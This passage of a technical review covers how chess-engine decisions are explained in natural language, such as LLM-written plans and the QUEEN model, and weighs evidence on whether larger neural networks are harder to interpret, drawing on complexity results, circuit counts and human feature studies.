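Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether someone plays better after reading it. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, turned engine analysis into written plans. Their program builds a small tree with the engine's best move for the player and up to three strong replies by the opponent at each turn. A language model then describes the tree.

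A person or another language model uses the plan to play out a puzzle, and Stockfish scores the final position. A program chooses the opponent's moves. At each turn it tries up to three replies, gets the player's answer to each, and continues with the reply that the player handled worst. A plan that covers only the expected line will therefore fail if the player can't cope with other replies.

OpenAI's o3, a language model from 2025, averaged 0.622 without help across 100 puzzles, on a scale of winning chances from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.813 with a plan and 0.851 with the raw tree. Perfect play would have scored 0.877. Naming the puzzle's themes, such as a fork, didn't improve o3's score, which was 0.611. A weaker model gained more from the themes than o3 did, but much less than it gained from a plan. A concept may help explain why a move works, but a player also needs to know what to do next.

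The researchers also tested 30 students on chess book puzzles that came with the book's own explanations. The best possible average in this test was 0.722.

| Help given | Opponent follows the main line | Opponent tries up to three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Explanation from the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Plan from o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of help improved play. The language model's plans did slightly better than the book on the main line and slightly worse when the opponent varied, but these differences are small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.12 to 0.13.

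This measures how useful a plan is, and a plan can be useful without giving any reasons. "Take on h7, then give check from h5" could lead a player to the best result without explaining anything. When Press and Golubev converted plans from this method into motifs, the motifs scored only 2.4%, or 2.8% with extra help. The low scores aren't surprising, because instructions on what to play are hard to express as a property of the final board.

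### A model that plays and explains

In all these methods, the language model explains an engine's choice. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, trained a single model, QUEEN, to choose moves and explain them. QUEEN joins a Leela network to a small general-purpose language model, which can use Leela's activations for each square as it writes.

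The researchers first taught the combined model to answer simple questions, such as which pieces attack d5 after a given move. They then trained it on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol and improved it in seven rounds. In each round, the model explains a position and then the positions after three promising moves. Another language model merges these into a longer explanation that includes why the alternatives are worse. The program discards any merged explanation whose main line is illegal, or is worse than the original's main line where the two first differ, and trains the model on the rest. This is meant to teach the model to produce the improved explanation in one step, without looking at the later positions separately.

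Its estimated rating on the Lichess scale rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. The best general-purpose language model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2201. These ratings measure how good the recommended moves are, which matters because a bad move is bad advice however well it is explained.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked the lines QUEEN gives to support its moves. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least ten percentage points. On 1,000 ordinary positions, 97.1% of QUEEN's first moves were not mistakes, but only 66.6% of its complete lines were free of mistakes, compared with 63.0% of Gemini's lines.

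One concern was that QUEEN might copy Leela's choice and make up reasons for it. The researchers tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. This is fairly good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that the written reasons led to the choice. In a shortened explanation the researchers print, the text names a pawn promotion as the best move before it describes what follows. Since the model writes one word after another, reasons that come after the move can't have affected the decision to name it. Researchers could learn more by having the model write its analysis first, then changing a key claim and seeing whether it recommends another move.

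The written explanations are the weakest part of the results. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol rated QUEEN's explanations 4.45 for fluency, 3.51 for considering sensible alternatives, and 2.76 for using chess ideas correctly. It rated its own explanations 3.61 on that last measure. Bhaskar and colleagues think that false claims about motifs can get through the merging step into the next round of training. Their filter compares moves, so it can keep an explanation that has good moves but wrong reasons.

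The ratings for chess ideas may also be too generous. In Hebbar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 missed 48% of a set of confirmed errors when it judged claims without chess tools, and 21% with them.

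## Do larger networks become harder to explain?

People often assume that a network becomes harder to explain as it grows. The assumption is difficult to test because "harder" can mean several things:

- a person would need longer to work through the calculation
- a computer would need longer to find an explanation
- more explanations would fit the network equally well
- people would find its neurons or sparse features harder to interpret
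- its concepts would be further from the ones that people use

A larger network could be worse in one of these ways and better in another. Size here means the number of parameters, the weights and other numbers learned in training.

### Working through the calculation

Monroe and colleagues compared how well several chess networks play without search. In the table, each network plays the move that leads to its best value output. Leela-CF is a Leela network with the Chessformer design, Leela-CNN is an older Leela network, and the other three come from earlier research on chess without search.

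| Network | Parameters | Operations for one evaluation | Elo without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-9M | 9 million | 0.7 billion | 2044 |
| AC-136M | 136 million | 10.8 billion | 2257 |
| AC-270M | 270 million | 21.4 billion | 2299 |
| Leela-CNN | 195 million | 12.5 billion | 2168 |
| Leela-CF | 191 million | 7.6 billion | 2466 |

At one operation per second, a person would need more than 20 years to evaluate a single position with the smallest of these networks, and about 240 years with Leela-CF. Larger networks do require longer calculations, but even the smallest network's calculation is far too long for a person to follow. People have trouble with much smaller models too. The participants who saw eight coefficients for apartment prices were worse at predicting their model's output than those who saw two.

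The number of parameters also doesn't reliably show how long the calculation is. Leela-CNN is about the same size as Leela-CF but needs over 60% more operations. The popular form of NNUE looks up at most 15,360 of its 10.5 million first-layer parameters for one position (256 for each of 30 pieces, from each player's side), or about 0.15%. Its designers could add tables for more situations without making any single evaluation longer.

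### Finding an explanation by computer

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how long a computer needs to explain a model's answer. Their models take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no answer. For a game evaluator, that answer could be whether it prefers move A to move B. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

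| Question about one answer | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it, whatever the others are? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a particular set of features guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

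The labels refer to classes of hard problems. Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete, coNP-complete or #P-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

Linear models are easy to explain, as a small example shows. Suppose a linear model outputs yes when its score is at least 0, and a position has four features worth +50, +30, +20 and −40, for a score of 60. To reverse the output with the fewest changes, we remove the largest positive features first. Removing the +50 feature lowers the score to 10, and removing the +30 feature as well lowers it to −20, so the minimum is two changes. The +50 feature is also enough to guarantee a yes, because even if the +30 and +20 features are absent and the −40 feature is present, the score is 50 − 40 = 10.

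This works because each feature always adds the same amount. In a neural network, changing either of two features alone might not affect the answer, but changing both might reverse it, so a program may have to try many combinations. Thirty features have 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three and more than a billion sets in all.

Counting exactly how many input combinations produce a yes is hard even for linear models, although a program can quickly find a close estimate. For neural networks in general, a program probably can't quickly find even a good estimate.

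These are worst-case results, so they show that some networks are hard to explain in this sense, but not that Stockfish's network is one of them. They also don't identify a size at which networks become hard to explain, because hard cases exist even among networks with only a few layers.

In a separate proof, Barceló and colleagues show that for the question about the fewest changes, networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36, provided that the weights have few digits and an unproven assumption about classes of problems is true. They don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, because most definitions depend on people.

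*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach to global questions, which are about a model's overall logic, such as whether an evaluator generally undervalues king safety. These may be hard to answer even for a model that makes it easy to answer local questions, such as why it prefers a particular move.

The work needed to attribute an evaluation to individual pieces usually depends more on the number of pieces on the board than on the size of the network. Computing exact Shapley values takes twice as much work with each added piece. Even if a network with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as long for each evaluation, that increases the work only about as much as adding three or four pieces. Going from 14 pieces to 24 multiplies the work by 1,024, whatever the size of the network.

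Tracing the computation inside a network, however, takes longer as the network grows, because there are more parts to test. Litman's version of Maia-3, for example, had 128 attention heads. A network with twice as many would need twice as many tests, and each test would take about twice as long, so the total time would roughly quadruple.

### How many explanations fit the same network?

Even if a computer finds an explanation quickly, a different one may fit equally well. Take the earlier example of the two opposing bishops, now with x and y equal to 1 for a bishop on light squares and 0 for one on dark squares. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of x and y is 1, a function known as XOR. A network could calculate it as

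(x and not y) or (y and not x)

or as

(x or y) and not (x and y)

The two calculations always give the same answer, but only the lower one has a step that detects two bishops on light squares.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on functions like this and counted the explanations that passed standard tests. They searched in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and then for logical steps that match each circuit's neurons. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to interventions as its steps would.

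One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 altogether. When the researchers started from two algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the neurons, including perfect matches for both.

They then changed the number of neurons in each hidden layer:

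| Median number of valid explanations | 2 neurons per layer | 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with an interpretation | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms matched to neurons | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true number of circuit explanations is higher, because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits.

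Much of the growth probably comes from having more candidates to try. A network of this kind has 10 connections when its hidden layers have two neurons each and 40 when they have five. The number of possible sets of connections therefore rises from about a thousand to about a trillion, much faster than the number of valid explanations does.

These results don't justify extending the trend to Leela-CF, which has millions of times as many parameters as any of these networks. A network that learns only one logical function may have enough spare capacity for many alternative circuits. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell as they added functions, up to about four. A chess evaluator has to account for many things at once, so it may have less spare capacity than its size suggests.

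The researchers also tested a larger network, which learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the whole network has any valid circuits, it has at least that many. So rival explanations can survive in a larger network. But the layers they searched were only three neurons wide, so the test can't show how the number of circuits grows when wide layers do most of the computation.

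Whether rival explanations matter depends on their use. If two accounts both predict how the score changes when a bishop changes colour, a player has little reason to care which is right. A programmer who wants to edit the step for two light-squared bishops does need to know, because the network may not have such a step. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

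### Can people read the individual features?

Most tests of how well people understand single units have used networks that process images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine such networks in 2023. People looked at images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The researchers concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret.

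In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that test. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones that activated the unit moderately and revealed little about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong image without understanding the unit. Relative to its own baseline, the network that had seemed less interpretable scored higher on the original test.

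They then tested the sparse features of six vision transformers. After seeing where a feature was active in several images, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active. Chance would give a score of 50. In other trials, people described a feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Network | Location score | Similarity of descriptions |
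|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

ViT-S and ViT-B both learned from labelled images, but ViT-B's layers are twice as wide. People located ViT-B's features more accurately, and their descriptions of those features were slightly more similar to one another. The descriptions fitted the images about equally well for both networks. This comparison gives no sign that the larger network is harder to interpret, though one pair can't establish a trend.

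The other four networks are about the same size as ViT-B and learned in different ways, mostly without labels for each image. All four scored lower than ViT-B, so differences in training may matter more than size. Performance on other tasks didn't predict the scores either, although six networks are too few to rule out a connection. Features that were active in a small part of an image tended to be easier to understand.

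People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a network. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in both columns of the table.

A larger network may have more features to inspect, even if each one stays readable. Colin and colleagues extracted 3,840 features from ViT-S and 7,680 from ViT-B. At one minute per feature, a person would need 64 hours to inspect the first set and 128 hours for the second. Inspecting the nearly half a million features that Lin, Jin and colleagues extracted from Leela's BT4 would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

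### Language models built around concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can become easier to interpret as they grow. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which built the models and chose the measures of interpretability.

Each model has an extra stage just before its output that represents the text as a sum of concepts. Over 33,000 of these have names. The model also learns unnamed ones, and a remainder covers whatever the concepts miss. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions, as in a linear evaluator.

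Guide Labs trained models with a thousandfold range of compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Four measures improved as compute increased:

- how accurately the model detects the named concepts in a text
- how independent the named and unnamed concepts are of each other
- how much of the output comes from concepts instead of the remainder
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its name

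The first three measures correspond to goals that training directly rewards, so their improvement with more compute is unsurprising. Training didn't directly reward the match between concepts and their names, so that improvement is more interesting, but a language model rated the match. None of the four measures tests whether people understand the explanations.

The measure of how much comes from concepts is also easy to misread. It is

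(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |r|)

where k is the contribution of the named concepts to a word's score, u is that of the unnamed concepts and r is the remainder. The largest model, Steerling-8B, averaged 0.876. A model with k = 1, u = 6 and r = 1 would score 0.875, almost the same, even though seven-eighths of the total came from parts without names.

Compute also combines model size and the amount of text the model learns from. When Madsen and colleagues separated them, larger models were better mainly at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups independent. The match between concepts and their names depended mainly on the amount of text. So with the same compute, a smaller model that learned from more text did better on the measure closest to human concepts.

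The smallest models also had to represent the same list of concepts as the largest, so the concept stage made up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Some of the improvement with scale may come from the rest of the model having a larger share of the parameters.

This is still good evidence that a larger network doesn't have to be harder to explain when its designers train it to use named concepts. It is much weaker evidence about Stockfish and Leela, whose developers train their networks to play well.

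### Separating size from everything else

For games, a fair test of this question is hard to find. It would require training evaluators of several sizes on the same positions and in the same way, then comparing how well people could explain them.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied programs like AlphaZero that play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. They focused on the strongest program but also evaluated others of different widths and depths. These programs learn by playing against themselves, so programs of different sizes also learn from different positions, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

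The study does show how to make such comparisons fairer. The researchers used probes to detect nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, and found that the best layer to probe depended on the situation. Probes worked best on the last layers when a pattern could win the game at once, and on the middle layers when it was useful only in the long run. Comparing the tenth layer of a shallow network with the tenth layer of a deep one could therefore be misleading. It would be better to compare the best layer of each.

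Lovering and colleagues also built positions in which the program could win only by using the pattern correctly. For example, if White plays in one of the two empty cells of a bridge, Black must play in the other. Running the same positions through networks of different sizes would show whether each network uses a pattern, as well as whether a probe can detect it.

The Maia-3 networks would be good candidates for a controlled test. Monroe and colleagues trained versions with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters on games from Lichess, and each version has a value output. The networks predicted a human player's move 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1% of the time, respectively, but the researchers did not compare how easy they were to explain. The smallest version has a simplified attention design, so comparing the other two would better isolate the effect of size. Researchers could adapt the clicking test by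 showing players several boards on which a feature is active, then asking them to point to the squares where it would be active on a new board.

Without a test like this, other differences are easy to mistake for an effect of size. Leela-CF and Leela-CNN have almost the same number of parameters, but Leela-CF is about 300 Elo points stronger without search. If one were harder to explain, its size could not be the reason. Litman found that the heads that mattered most in Maia-3 were in deeper layers when the model imitated stronger players, although its weights stayed the same. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts were harder to read in deeper layers, but they compared layers within one network, so their result is not direct evidence about larger networks.

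The choice of positions can also make a larger network look harder to explain. Suppose a method gives a good explanation for 80% of easy positions and 40% of hard ones, for either of two networks. Researchers test each network only on puzzles that it solves. For the small network, 90% of these are easy, so the method succeeds on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of them. For the large network, only 60% are easy, so the method succeeds on 64%. The large network seems harder to explain, even though the method works equally well for both at each level of difficulty.

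Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, which made sense because they were looking for signs of look-ahead. To compare network sizes, they would need to test both networks on the same positions, using pairs of moves that both networks rank the same way.
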